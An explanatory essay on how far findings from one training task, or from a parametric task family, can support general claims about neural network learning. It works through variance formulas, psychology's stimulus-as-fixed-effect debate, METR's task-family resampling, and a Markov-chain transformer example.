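# Task Families and Single Tasks as Evidence for Claims About How Neural Networks Learn

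## Tasks, task families and claims about learning

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights, which a computer sets by repeatedly correcting them on examples. Researchers who study how networks learn ask when an ability appears during training, whether it appears suddenly or gradually, and what solution the network learns. They often work on one small task, such as addition with remainders, because small networks train quickly and researchers can inspect the result. People then repeat the conclusions as claims about neural networks in general. Whether those claims are justified depends on whether the results hold when someone changes the task slightly and reruns the experiment.

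### A training run

Training starts from random weights. The network receives a small batch of examples, and a formula called the loss turns its errors on that batch into a single number. The computer then works out how the loss would change if each weight moved slightly (the gradient) and shifts every weight a little in the direction that lowers it:

new weights = old weights − η × gradient of the loss

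Here η is the learning rate, which sets the size of the step. This procedure is called stochastic gradient descent (SGD), and *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* (Lavie, Levi and Kahn, 2026) reviews it. An epoch is one pass through all the training examples, and a run can last for many epochs. The loss curve plots the loss against the number of steps, and most claims about when or how suddenly a network learns are claims about the shape of this curve.

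A network can reach a low loss by memorising its training examples, so researchers also test it on examples held back from training. Training accuracy is the share of training examples it answers correctly, and test accuracy, also called validation accuracy, is the same share for the held-back examples. In *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, Song and Ye (2026) use a typical set-up based on division modulo a prime p, where numbers wrap round to 0 after p − 1. They list all p(p − 1) valid pairs of numbers, train on a random half and test on the other half. A network that answers the unseen half correctly has generalised.

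Two runs with identical settings still differ, because the initial weights and the order of the examples are chosen at random. The seed is the number that fixes these random choices. *PolyPythias* (2025) added nine new seeds at each of five language-model sizes, 45 runs in all, to study how much the seed matters. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) varied the two sources of randomness separately and together, with five runs for each condition. The standard deviation of the loss was 0.0082 when both the initial weights and the data order varied, 0.0076 when only the weights varied and 0.0072 when only the order varied, so either source alone produces most of the spread. Repeated seeds measure this noise within one task, but not how much the result would differ on another task.

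### Tasks and families of tasks

Researchers define "task" in different ways. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) divides a learning system into architecture, data, task and learning rule, so "task" covers only the objective. *Using a thousand optimization tasks to learn hyperparameter search strategies* (2020) includes the loss function, the dataset and the initialisation in the task. A definition between these two is more useful for testing whether a conclusion holds on a new problem. Under this definition, a task is a process that generates data, together with the objective used in training or testing. It excludes the network and its starting weights so that the problem can change while the learner stays the same.

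In sparse parity, for example, the input is a string of n random bits. The label depends on a fixed subset of k bits, and is 1 if an odd number of them are 1 and 0 otherwise. The other n − k bits are irrelevant, and the network is not told which bits matter. If n = 10, k = 3 and the relevant bits are 2, 5 and 9, the string 0110100010 has label 1 because all three relevant bits are 1. The label would change to 0 if bit 5 were flipped, but would stay the same if only bit 3 were.

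*Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* (Barak, Edelman and colleagues, 2022) explains that the task is hard to learn because the parity of any wrong subset has zero correlation with the label, even if only one bit in the subset is wrong. A learner that has found two of the three relevant bits but guesses the third wrongly scores 50%, which is chance, so its accuracy doesn't show how close it is to the right subset. With 50 input bits, there are 19,600 possible subsets of three bits and 230,300 of four.

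Since n and k can take many values, sparse parity is a task family, which is a set of tasks produced by one generator with adjustable settings. Each setting is a task parameter. Changing n or k gives a new member of the family. So does randomly flipping a small share of the labels, which adds the noise level as another parameter. *A Scalable Test Problem Generator for Sequential Transfer Optimization* (2023) writes the same idea formally as a set of functions f(x; a), where the optimiser adjusts x and the vector a specifies the task. Google's *Part 2*, a tutorial for the learned_optimization library, treats a family as a probability distribution over tasks, where the program samples a configuration and builds the task from it. The library can also convert any single task into a family with no configurable values, and a one-task experiment can reasonably be described as studying such a family.

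Researchers can extend a task family by adding parameters. *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (Michaud, Liu and colleagues, 2023) combines many sparse parity problems in one dataset, each with its own relevant subset of input bits, and adds control bits that indicate which problem the network faces. Researchers can then also vary the number of subtasks and how steeply their frequency falls from the most common to the rarest.

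A nearby variant is a task that differs from the original in one or a few parameters and that we would expect the original claim to cover. For the claim that networks learn sparse parity abruptly, n = 60 is a nearby variant of n = 50, but classifying photographs is not. The change need not be to a numerical parameter. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) built 32 variants of four tasks by keeping the rule that links input to output and changing surface features such as the number of people involved. If authors don't say how far their claim extends, anyone retesting it has to infer the range from their wording.

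### Four subjects of study

A scaling law is a fitted formula that relates loss or performance to model size, data or compute. It is usually a power law such as L(N) = L∞ + A/N^α, where N is the number of weights, L∞ is the loss that remains however large the model grows, and A and α are constants that researchers estimate from a series of runs.

Emergence is the appearance of an ability at some scale after little or no visible progress at smaller scales. Wei and colleagues gave the standard definition in 2022, that an ability is emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones don't. *Emergence* (2025) repeats this definition. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) objects that the definition describes the shape of a graph and leaves out the internal mechanism.

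Grokking is generalisation that happens long after a model has fitted its training data. Xu, Vardi and Safran (2026), in *To Grok Grokking*, split it into stages: the model overfits early, its test performance stays poor for a long time, and its test error eventually becomes small. There is no agreed minimum delay, and *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (2025) notes that the characteristics people associate with the word have changed since it was introduced in 2022.

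In-context learning (ICL) means solving a problem from examples in the prompt, without any change to the weights. For example, a model might be given several pairs of numbers that follow a hidden linear rule and then have to predict the partner of a new number. Each hidden rule is an in-context task, so a training mixture can contain thousands of such tasks.

### Five kinds of claim

A learning-dynamics claim is about the course of training or about change with scale. Different evidence would refute different claims, so it helps to sort them before looking at any retest. All the examples in the table use sparse parity, and some are invented.

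| Kind of claim | Example | What would count as a reversal |
|---|---|---|
| A phenomenon exists | Accuracy stays near 50% for most of training, then jumps | Accuracy climbs steadily from the start |
| A trend has a sign | Training takes more steps as k grows | Training takes fewer steps as k grows |
| A threshold lies somewhere | Networks need about 1,000 training examples to generalise | No amount of data separates failure from success, or 1,000 examples fall clearly on the wrong side |
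| One method beats another | Optimiser A solves the task sooner than optimiser B | B solves it sooner than A |
| A network learns a particular algorithm | The network computes the parity of the relevant bits | The network looks up memorised strings |

Existence claims, which look the simplest, depend on a choice about how often the result has to occur. Barak and colleagues counted a configuration as a success if at least 20% of 25 random trials reached 100% accuracy, for at least one of four learning rates. Song and Ye use a far stricter rule for grokking. For each seed, they measure the gap between the epoch at which training accuracy reaches 99% and the epoch at which validation accuracy reaches 98%, and they call grokking consistent only if the gap is positive in all ten seeds. Both rules are sensible for their purpose, since the first tests whether success is possible and the second tests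 whether a delay is dependable. A retest that swapped one rule for the other could appear to reverse the original finding even if nothing else had changed.

Thresholds are the hardest of the five to assess. Song and Ye define theirs as the smallest model, among those measured, that meets the ten-seed criterion, so others can at least check it. But thresholds nearly always move when the task changes. In Barak and colleagues' experiments, the number of steps needed to learn sparse parity depends heavily on n and k, and nobody would call that a refutation. A moved threshold counts as a reversal only if it crosses a setting that the claim had placed on one side of it, or if it disappears, as when Song and Ye found no model size that grokked consistently for the primes 197 and 199.

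Trends and comparisons of methods are easier to judge because each has a direction. That direction stays the same if a slope halves or if the better method wins by a smaller margin.

### Changes that are not changes of task

Published disagreements often seem to show that a conclusion depends on the task when something else changed. The components that Simon and colleagues list are a good checklist for finding what changed, because a retest can differ from the original study in its architecture or learning rule as easily as in its data.

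Sometimes a result depends on the model rather than the task. Barak and colleagues trained different networks on the same sparse parity task and saw a long plateau in the error for almost all of them. In two configurations with polynomial activation functions (the non-linear step inside each unit), the error fell from the start. Anyone who had tested only those two would have concluded that sparse parity has no plateau.

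Hyperparameters are settings such as the learning rate or the weight decay, a constant pull of the weights towards zero. Xu and colleagues prove for a simple linear model, and show experimentally for others, that changing hyperparameters alone can amplify grokking or remove it. The number of training examples belongs with these settings, at least when the examples come from an unchanged generator, because drawing more of them changes the learner's resources but not the process that generates them.

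Changing the metric can also change the conclusion without any new training. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) summarises the best-known case. Schaeffer and colleagues argued in 2023 that sharp jumps in language-model abilities can come from all-or-nothing scores such as exact match, while the underlying probabilities improve smoothly.

Researchers can disagree about which algorithm a network has learned because they analyze it differently. Earlier work on modular addition described two circuits, the "clock", which adds angles on a circle, and the "pizza", which averages points on it. It also showed that hyperparameters influence which circuit appears. In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) argue that both circuits implement the same, more abstract algorithm. On this view, networks with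 different circuits can have learned the same algorithm, so a retest has to describe the new network at the same level of abstraction as the old one for the comparison to be informative.

In practice, these changes also occur together. Raising the modulus in Song and Ye's set-up from 113 to 139 makes the division table larger, so half of it supplies 9,591 training examples instead of 6,328. It also adds 26 possible answers. Changing k in sparse parity is cleaner, since it leaves the inputs and the 50% chance accuracy unchanged, but raising n gives the network more inputs and therefore usually more weights. The old learning rate may also suit the new task badly, but retuning it means that two things have changed. Ideally, a retest reports results with both the old learning rate and a retuned one.

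### Held, weakened and reversed

Three labels describe the result of retesting a claim on a variant. The claim *held* if the variant gives the same qualitative answer, by the original criterion and at roughly the original strength. It *weakened* if the effect is in the same direction but is much smaller, or appears only on some variants or seeds. It *reversed* if the qualitative answer changed in one of the ways in the table. Each label needs a note of what the retest changed, because a reversal that follows a change of optimiser is not evidence about tasks.

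All three require differences larger than the variation between seeds. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) examines the effect of training a language model on synthetic data before ordinary text. On BLiMP, a test of grammatical judgement, the effect ranged from −0.3 to +0.9 points across three seeds of one configuration. Because the sign changed between seeds on the same task, a sign change of that size on a new task would not count as a reversal.

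How well a claim holds up depends on its wording as well as the data. Barak and colleagues found that the number of steps needed to learn sparse parity grows roughly as a power of the number of input bits on small problems, and that the exponent increases on larger ones. These results support the claim that more input bits require more training, but weaken the claim that a single power law gives the number of steps.

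## What one task can and cannot show

Researchers who run 100 seeds on one sparse parity problem still cannot tell how much an effect varies from task to task, and any general claim depends on that variation.

### Seeds and tasks

Take a comparison of two optimisers, A and B, where the effect is how much sooner A solves the task. The result for task t and seed s is

y(t, s) = μ + d(t) + e(t, s)

Here μ is the average effect over all the tasks that the claim covers, d(t) is the amount by which task t differs from that average, and e(t, s) is the seed noise. The variance of d is the between-task variance, τ², and the variance of e is σ². If the researchers draw T tasks at random, run S seeds on each and average all the results, their estimate of μ has variance

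τ²/T + σ²/(TS)

All the seeds on a task share the same d(t), so only adding tasks, not seeds, can average it out. The table applies the formula to a total of 100 runs with τ = σ = 1.

| Tasks | Seeds per task | Variance from tasks | Variance from seeds | Total variance | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 1.00 | 0.01 | 1.01 | 1.00 |
| 5 | 20 | 0.20 | 0.01 | 0.21 | 0.46 |
| 20 | 5 | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.06 | 0.24 |
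| 50 | 2 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.17 |
| 100 | 1 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.14 |

The seed term is the same in every row because every row uses 100 runs. Twenty tasks with five seeds each give a variance of 0.06, compared with 1.01 for one task with 100 seeds.

The one-task study also looks far more precise than it is. The variation across its seeds would give a standard error of 0.1, so any effect beyond about ±0.2 would count as statistically significant. Even if the average effect over all tasks were zero, the study would find a significant effect about 85% of the time, because most tasks have an effect of their own that is larger than 0.2 in one direction or the other. Such a finding would usually be correct for the task studied, but extending it to tasks in general would be a mistake.

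Using one task instead of many matters little if τ is small. With σ = 1 and τ = 0.1, one task with 100 seeds gives a variance of 0.02 and twenty tasks with five seeds each give about 0.01, so the single task is nearly as good. But researchers need at least two tasks to estimate τ. The variance of the task averages is, in expectation, τ² + σ²/S, so they can estimate τ² by subtracting σ²/S from the measured variance. If σ² is 1 and the averages of twenty tasks with five seeds each have a variance of 1.2, the estimate of τ² is 1.2 − 0.2 = 1.0. Such estimates are rough with few tasks. The standard error of the measured spread is about 16% of its value with twenty tasks and 35% with five.

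The last row of the table has the lowest variance, but with one seed per task we can't separate task differences from seed noise. Adding a task can also take more work than adding a seed, since somebody has to build it. If building a task takes as much effort as c runs, the best number of seeds per task is (σ/τ)√c, which is five when σ = τ and c = 25. In a parametric family, a new task takes almost no work to build, and the best design has many tasks with perhaps two seeds each.

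### How often the direction changes

For trends and comparisons of methods, the same model gives the share of tasks on which the direction is the opposite of the average. Suppose that μ is positive and that the true effects follow a normal distribution. The effect on a random task is then μ + τZ, where Z is a standard normal variable, and it is negative whenever Z is below −μ/τ. The probability of this is

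Φ(−μ/τ)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. It is 16% when μ equals τ, 31% when μ is half of τ and 2% when μ is twice τ. More seeds wouldn't lower these figures, because they describe true effects.

A retest compares one task with another, not with the average. If a share p of tasks has the opposite sign from the average, two random tasks disagree in sign with probability 2p(1 − p). That is 27% when μ equals τ and 43% when μ is half of τ, so two studies could easily contradict each other without either containing an error. These percentages assume a normal distribution. Without that assumption, Cantelli's inequality guarantees only that p is at most τ²/(τ² + μ²), or 50% when μ equals τ.

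Claims that a phenomenon exists, or that networks learn a particular algorithm, have no sign, and a retest either reverses them or doesn't. If a claim reverses on a share r of tasks, the chance that n independent tasks show no reversal is (1 − r)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for r gives a 95% upper bound on the reversal rate:

1 − 0.05^(1/n)

After one task without a reversal, the 95% upper confidence bound on the true reversal rate is still 95%. After ten such tasks it is 26%, and it takes 59 to bring it below 5%. The task on which the phenomenon was first noticed shouldn't count towards the total, since the claim came from it.

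A sensible estimate of the reversal rate is usually lower than the bound. If every value of r is considered equally likely at the start, the expected rate is 33% after one retest without a reversal and 8% after ten. The bound and these estimates all assume that the tasks are independent. Ten neighbouring moduli may well pass or fail together, and would then provide little more evidence than one.

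### The same problem in psychology

Psychologists ran into this problem when choosing words for experiments. In a typical experiment, participants see 20 nouns and 20 verbs, and the researchers ask which kind people recognise faster. Herbert Clark criticised the usual analysis in a 1973 paper on what he called the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy. Researchers treated the participants as a random sample of people but treated the words as the only words of interest, and then drew conclusions about nouns and verbs in general. A few unusual nouns could produce the whole difference, and testing more people on the same words would make it look more certain.

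Clark proposed a stricter test that combines two statistics. F1 tests the effect against differences between participants, and F2 tests it against differences between words. The combined statistic, min F′ = F1F2/(F1 + F2), is always smaller than either. If F1 is 8 and F2 is 5, both pass the usual threshold of about 4, but min F′ is 3.1 and fails. Seminar slides by Schuurman (2011) show an effect that was significant by participants and marginal by items, but had a p-value of 0.195 on the combined test.

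As Schuurman recounts, Raaijmakers and colleagues replied in 1999 that researchers often don't choose their items randomly or independently, and that careful matching or counterbalancing removes much of the bias. This reply applies only partly to neural networks. If both optimisers run on the same tasks, a hard task slows both, so much of its difficulty cancels out of the comparison. But some tasks suit one optimiser better than the other, and those differences, which τ² measures, remain.

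Pictures cause the same problem as words. *Fixing the stimulus-as-fixed-effect fallacy in task fMRI* compares the standard analysis of brain-imaging experiments with one that treats the stimuli, as well as the participants, as a random sample. The main standardised effects were much smaller in the second analysis, probably because the experiments used few stimuli. The paper notes that most researchers would distrust a comparison of five highly variable people with five others, yet many routinely make the same comparison with stimuli.

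Tal Yarkoni applied the argument to psychology as a whole in *The generalizability crisis* (2022). He argued that researchers usually model differences between people as random but seldom do the same for stimuli, tasks or research sites, although they clearly mean to generalise over those too. He showed that this can greatly inflate the rate of false positives. *Concerns About Theorizing, Relevance, Generalizability, and Methodology Across Two Crises*, a history of social psychology, quotes Epstein's earlier doubt that even a replicable result would be "sufficiently general across minor variations in stimulus conditions" to be useful.

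Yarkoni's article drew 38 published commentaries, and he began his *Replies to commentaries on the generalizability crisis* (2022) by asking how serious the problems are. Braver and Braver accepted the concern but not the pessimism in *We need to be braver about the generalizability crisis* (2022), and pointed to remedies ranging from small improvements in method to meta-analysis. Lakens, Tunç and Tunç rejected the diagnosis in *There is no generalizability crisis* (2022). They argued that nobody can define the set of all possible ways to measure a psychological concept, so a study has nothing to sample from, and that such a concept is more than its measurements anyway.

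This objection is weaker for a computer-generated task family such as sparse parity, because the generator defines every member of the family and anyone can draw from it at random. The objection is strong again when researchers extend a claim from sparse parity to neural networks in general, because nobody has a list of all the tasks that networks might learn.

### Resampling by task family

Some AI researchers already account for differences between tasks when they calculate uncertainty. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a page that the evaluation organisation METR updates with new results, gives each model a 50% time horizon. This is the length of task, measured by the time a human expert would need, at which the model should succeed half the time. Repeated attempts by the same model are analogous to seeds.

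On these tasks, results vary more between tasks than between attempts at the same task. METR looked at GPT-5, whose horizon was about 2 hours 17 minutes, on tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours. It succeeded on every attempt at about a third of them, failed on every attempt at another third and had mixed results on the rest. If every attempt had been a coin toss, all six attempts would have had the same result on only about 3% of tasks.

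*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which introduced the time horizon, grouped similar tasks into families because a model's results within a family are correlated. METR's (2026) note on modelling assumptions describes a later set of about 230 tasks in about 80 families. To calculate a confidence interval, the program draws families at random with replacement, then tasks within those families, then attempts at those tasks. It then refits the success curve and repeats this many times. Resampling only the attempts would treat the 230 tasks as fixed, the practice Clark criticised.

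The estimate also gives each task a weight of one over the square root of its family's size, so a family of sixteen tasks has the total weight of four single tasks. When METR tests how well a curve predicts new results, it leaves out one whole family at a time, because a task left out alone might have a near-copy among the rest.

The resulting intervals are wide. METR (2026) gave Claude Opus 4.5 a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. For Claude Opus 4.6, the estimate was about 12 hours, with an interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, attributes this partly to the small number of very long tasks and partly to a benchmark that the model had nearly exhausted. METR considers the choice of tasks the most important source of uncertainty, often a factor of two in each direction. Removing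 the roughly 15% of tasks that are public lowered the Opus 4.6 estimate to 7 hours 11 minutes, almost entirely because of a handful of machine-learning research tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, have since reported that these capabilities are also becoming harder to measure.

### What a single system can establish

One task can settle some claims. If grokking occurs on one task, in enough runs to rule out luck, then grokking is possible. One counterexample also refutes a universal claim. In experiments by Barak and colleagues, two networks had no plateau on sparse parity, which refutes the claim that every network has one on that task. But many questions are about what networks usually do, and a single example or counterexample cannot settle those.

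Physics offers a better defence of simple systems. Simon and colleagues point out that physicists drew their intuition for much broader classes of system from a few solvable ones, such as the harmonic oscillator and the hydrogen atom, and expect the same of deep learning. But physicists learned about the oscillator from more than one spring, and their solution covers a whole parametric family. A mass m on a spring of stiffness k has a period of 2π√(m/k) for every m and k.

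The best solvable models of learning have the same property. A deep linear network is a neural network without its non-linear steps. In 2014 Saxe and colleagues showed that, with a suitable starting point and uncorrelated inputs of equal variance, such a network learns the separate components of its task independently. In suitable units of time, the strength a of each component grows as

da/dt = 2a(s − a)

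where s is the component's strength in the data. While a is small it grows exponentially at a rate of about 2s, so the network learns the strongest components first. The task enters the equation through s, and the theory therefore predicts how the order and timing change from one linear task to another. Simon and colleagues report similar behaviour in non-linear networks, which often learn simpler functions before more complex ones.

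Solvable systems can also mislead, as happened with the Ising model in physics. The model describes a magnet as a grid of arrows that tend to align with their neighbours. In 1925 Ernst Ising solved it for a one-dimensional chain, found no sudden change to a magnetised state at any temperature above absolute zero, and wrongly concluded that the three-dimensional model would have none either. In 1936 Rudolf Peierls showed that the two-dimensional model does have such a change. Ising's solution was correct, but changing one parameter, the number of dimensions, from one to two reversed the result.

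Sometimes a derivation shows that a result doesn't depend on the task. When gradient descent with learning rate η runs on a simple bowl-shaped loss of curvature λ, each step multiplies the distance from the bottom by 1 − ηλ, so the steps overshoot by more and more once λ exceeds 2/η. Simon and colleagues describe experiments where the largest curvature of a network's loss rose during training and then hovered near 2/η. The experiments they illustrate used three architectures on one set of photographs, CIFAR-10, but the threshold depends only on the learning rule, so there is good reason to expect it on other data. There is less reason to expect the rise towards the threshold everywhere, because nobody has a quantitative explanation of it for realistic non-linear networks.

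Simon and colleagues also argue that many behaviours of neural networks are universal. Convolutional networks and transformers, despite their different designs, reach similar accuracy on images when researchers match their computing, data and training recipes. Image generators with different architectures produce nearly identical pictures from the same random input. Networks develop similar internal representations when trained on different image collections, or even when one is trained on images and another on text. If learning dynamics were universal in this way, τ would be small and one task would be enough. But they note that nobody knows how far the similarity extends, and that it depends heavily on how researchers measure it. Their explanation also relies partly on statistical patterns shared by natural images, sounds and texts, which a string of random bits lacks.

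The paper warns that a theory suited to realistic deep learning will probably break down in many "small-scale, handcrafted, or otherwise special cases". A failure on modular addition therefore would not refute a theory of large language models, and a success would give it little support. Researchers who use a small task as evidence about large models need to explain why the mechanism should be the same in both.

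### Tasks that nobody drew at random

The variance formula assumes researchers draw their tasks at random from the set the claim covers. In practice, they pick tasks that train quickly, that others have used before or that show the effect clearly. Suppose the average effect is zero, τ is 1, and a researcher tries tasks until one has a positive effect, then publishes that one. The published effect will average 0.8, but the effect on the next random task is as likely to be negative as positive. The formula has no term for this bias, and picking more tasks the same way will not remove it.

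Koplenig (2019) makes the same argument about linguists who test hypotheses on collections of naturally occurring text. He argues that the assumptions needed to generalize from the collection to the language don't hold, and concludes that these linguists should give up significance tests. That seems too strong for task families, where the researcher controls the generator. If the generator draws n and k from a stated distribution, the tasks are a random sample and the formula applies, though only to that family and distribution.

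An average over tasks requires a distribution over those tasks. *On the Measure of a Model* (Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard, 2025) defines a model's generality as its expected performance over a probability measure Q on tasks. Changing Q can change the average, and even its sign, while the results on individual tasks stay the same. A researcher can avoid choosing Q by limiting the claim to the tasks tested or by judging a method by its worst task. Dhar and colleagues add that two models with the same average can fail on different tasks, one on the easiest and the other on the hardest.

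Their point applies to effects too. If an effect shrinks steadily as k grows and becomes negative at k = 6, reporting an average with random scatter around it is misleading, because the sign depends predictably on k. Time-horizon data show a similar pattern. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, fitted a flexible curve to results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. Tasks that take people 30 minutes were hardly more difficult for the AI systems than tasks that take 2 minutes, but outside that range difficulty rose steadily with the time people need. Increasing the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than increasing it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

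A confidence interval computed by resampling tasks describes only the uncertainty about more tasks of the same kind. METR took most of its tasks from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and made them self-contained enough to score automatically. METR expects time horizons across all economically valuable work to range over several orders of magnitude, far more than the factor of two it often finds by resampling.

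## A worked example: one parameter decides whether training gets stuck

In some task families, a conclusion is true only on one side of a boundary. *Attention with Markov* (Makkuva, Bondaschi and colleagues, 2024) identifies such a boundary in a very simple prediction task and calculates where it lies.

### The chain and two ways to predict it

The data are strings of 0s and 1s from a Markov chain, a random process where the next symbol depends only on the current one. The chain switches from 0 to 1 with probability p and from 1 to 0 with probability q. With p = q = 0.2, the strings contain long runs, such as 0000011110000. With p = q = 0.8, they mostly alternate, as in 0101101010.

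In the long run, the share of 1s settles at π₁ = p/(p + q) and the share of 0s at π₀ = q/(p + q). These shares are the chain's stationary distribution. If p = 0.2 and q = 0.3, for example, 40% of the symbols are 1s.

The network reads the string so far and outputs a probability that the next symbol is 1. Its loss is the average of −ln(the probability it gave to the symbol that came next), in units called nats. A constant predictor ignores the current symbol and always outputs π₁. Its loss is

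h(π₁), where h(x) = −x ln x − (1 − x) ln(1 − x)

The best predictor uses the current symbol. It outputs p after a 0 and 1 − q after a 1, and its loss is

[q h(p) + p h(q)] / (p + q)

The two predictors are identical when p + q = 1, because a 1 is then equally likely after either symbol.

### Tied weights

Makkuva and colleagues studied a one-layer transformer, a small version of the networks behind current language models. It turns each symbol into a vector called an embedding. An attention layer adds information from earlier symbols, and a feed-forward layer transforms the result. The output layer multiplies the final vector by an output vector and adds a constant, the bias, to get the logit, ln(P/(1 − P)), where P is the predicted probability of a 1. The embedding also has a direct path to the output layer that bypasses the attention and feed-forward layers.

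Weight tying means using one vector, e, as both the embedding and the output vector. It is common in large language models, but it restricts what the direct path can do. A 1 adds e to the network's internal vector, and the output layer multiplies by e again, so the direct path makes the logit higher after a 1 than after a 0 by ‖e‖², the squared length of e. This can't be negative. The best predictor needs a difference of

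ln[(1 − p)(1 − q) / (pq)]

which is positive if p + q is below 1 and negative if it is above 1. Below 1, the direct path is enough. Above 1, another part of the network has to reverse the sign.

### What the theorems prove

For every p and q between 0 and 1, the network can represent the best predictor with some setting of its tied weights. But if p + q is above 1, there is also a bad local minimum, where no small change to the weights lowers the loss although a better solution exists elsewhere. At this minimum, e is zero and the network makes the same prediction for every input.

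The threshold comes from what happens when e grows slightly from zero. If the attention and feed-forward layers contribute nothing and the network treats all positions alike, the loss changes by approximately

π₀π₁(p + q − 1)‖e‖²

When p + q is above 1, the loss rises and training pushes e back to zero. When p + q is below 1, the loss falls, so e keeps growing and the network starts to use the current symbol.

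The full proof allows small changes to all the weights and adds a term for the vectors that encode each symbol's position. This term is never negative, so it can't remove the minimum when p + q is above 1. When p + q is below 1, it can outweigh the negative term, so the same point may be a local minimum or a saddle point (a flat point where the loss falls in at least one direction). The theorem therefore doesn't rule out bad local minima below 1.

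Without tying, the output vector can point away from the embedding, and the direct path can produce a negative difference. Makkuva and colleagues prove that the best predictor is still available and that the bad local minimum found above 1 becomes a saddle point.

### What happened in training

These theorems describe the loss at different weights, but not where training ends. To find that out, Makkuva and colleagues trained networks on one chain from each side of the threshold, after searching for good hyperparameters. The losses in the table follow from the formulas above.

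| Chain | p + q | Constant predictor's loss | Best loss | Result with tied weights | Result without tying |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| p = 0.2, q = 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.673 | 0.545 | Best predictor | Best predictor |
| p = 0.5, q = 0.8 | 1.3 | 0.666 | 0.619 | Usually the constant predictor | Best predictor |

On the chain with p + q = 0.5, the average weights from five tied runs put the probability of a 1 at 0.199 after a 0 and 0.694 after a 1, compared with true values of 0.2 and 0.7. On the other chain, the tied vector shrank to a length of about 0.01, so the bias determined almost the whole prediction.

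Adding layers also helped on the chain with p + q = 1.3. Tied networks with two or more layers stayed at the constant predictor's loss for a while, then dropped to the best loss. *Learning In-context n-grams with Transformers* (2025) reports similar plateaus at the losses of simpler predictors for in-context learning.

The two chains are on opposite sides of the threshold, but they also differ in how much using the current symbol lowers the loss. The reduction is 0.128 nats on the first chain but only 0.047 on the second, so someone could argue that training failed on the second because there was less to gain.

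### Two chains that look equally hard

Comparing p = q = 0.2 with p = q = 0.8 removes this difference. Both chains produce equal numbers of 0s and 1s, so the constant predictor's loss is ln 2, or 0.693, for each. The best loss is also the same, because h(0.2) = h(0.8) = 0.2 × 1.609 + 0.8 × 0.223 = 0.500. Flipping every second symbol turns one chain into the other.

| | p = q = 0.2 | p = q = 0.8 |
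|---|---|---|
| Constant predictor's loss | 0.693 | 0.693 |
| Best loss | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| p + q | 0.4 | 1.6 |
| Logit difference needed | +2.77 | −2.77 |
| Change in loss as e grows from zero | −0.15‖e‖² | +0.15‖e‖² |
| Expected result with one layer and tied weights | Best predictor | Constant predictor |

The last row is a prediction from the theorems and from the experiments on the other two chains.

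A researcher who tested only p = q = 0.2 would conclude that one-layer transformers learn Markov chains, that tying the weights does no harm and that a second layer is unnecessary. A researcher who tested only p = q = 0.8 would conclude that these networks learn how common each symbol is but not how symbols follow one another, and would recommend untied weights or more layers. Running more seeds would probably only increase each researcher's confidence in these conclusions.

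A smaller change in the parameters can also cross the threshold. The chains with p = q = 0.45 and p = q = 0.55 lie on opposite sides of it, but the best loss for both is 0.688, and a stuck network's loss is only 0.005 nats higher. A researcher who looked only at the final loss could easily miss the difference. The excess loss from getting stuck grows smoothly from zero at the threshold, although the kind of solution that training finds changes abruptly there.

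### Where training starts

A follow-up shows that the outcome also depends on the initial weights. Makkuva, Bondaschi and colleagues (2024), in *Local to Global*, noticed that the weight matrices of trained networks had a very simple structure. This let them describe the network with just two numbers: e, now a single number for the size of the embedding, and w, for the strength and sign of the feed-forward layer. The logit difference between the two symbols becomes

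e²(1 + 2w|w|)

If w is below −1/√2 (about −0.71), the bracket is negative, which means the feed-forward layer is strong enough to reverse the sign.

In this reduced model, bad local minima exist on both sides of the threshold. They all have e = 0, but w is above −0.71 if p + q is above 1, and below −0.71 if p + q is below 1. Training usually starts from small random weights, so w begins near zero, which is close to the bad minima only when p + q is above 1. This explains why the original experiments found that networks got stuck only in that case.

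Makkuva and colleagues also derived where training ends from any start, assuming very small steps. Applied to the two chains, their conditions give these results:

| Starting values | p = q = 0.2 | p = q = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| e = 0.1, w = 0.1 | Best predictor | Stuck |
| e = 0.1, w = −1 | Stuck | Best predictor |
| e = 0.5, w = −1 | Best predictor | Best predictor |

Changing w from 0.1 to −1 while e stays at 0.1 swaps the results of the two chains. If e is then increased, training avoids the bad minima on both chains.

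These calculations leave out attention. With attention included, the researchers proved that training still converges but could not derive which initial weights lead to which solution, although small random weights behaved similarly in their experiments. When they trained the full one-layer transformer on the chain with p = 0.5 and q = 0.8, small random initial weights again led to the constant predictor's loss, but starting with every coordinate of the embedding at 0.5 and feed-forward weights of 1 and −1 led to the best loss.

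This result narrows the original claim, even though only the starting weights changed and not the task. The claim should be that tied one-layer networks tend to get stuck above 1 when they start from small random weights.

### Chains with a longer memory

In *Attention with Markov*, Makkuva and colleagues also tested a second-order chain, in which the next symbol depends on the symbol before the current one, with the same switching probabilities p and q. With p = 0.2 and q = 0.3, transformers ended at the constant predictor's loss, with or without tying and at every depth tried. Keeping p + q below 1 no longer prevented failure, and adding layers no longer cured it, as they had in the simpler chain.

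Limiting attention to recent symbols did help. A one-layer network reached the best loss with a window of up to about 50 symbols, but at 100 it output the constant prediction. With more layers, the largest window that worked was smaller.

Soltan Mohammadi (2026), in *Studying Transformer Behavior Under Markovian Input*, proved versions of the original theorems for second-order chains and ran tests on a more general kind, which has a separate probability for each pair of preceding symbols. Short windows still helped, as the predictions closely followed the true probabilities with a window of two symbols but strayed from them with larger windows.

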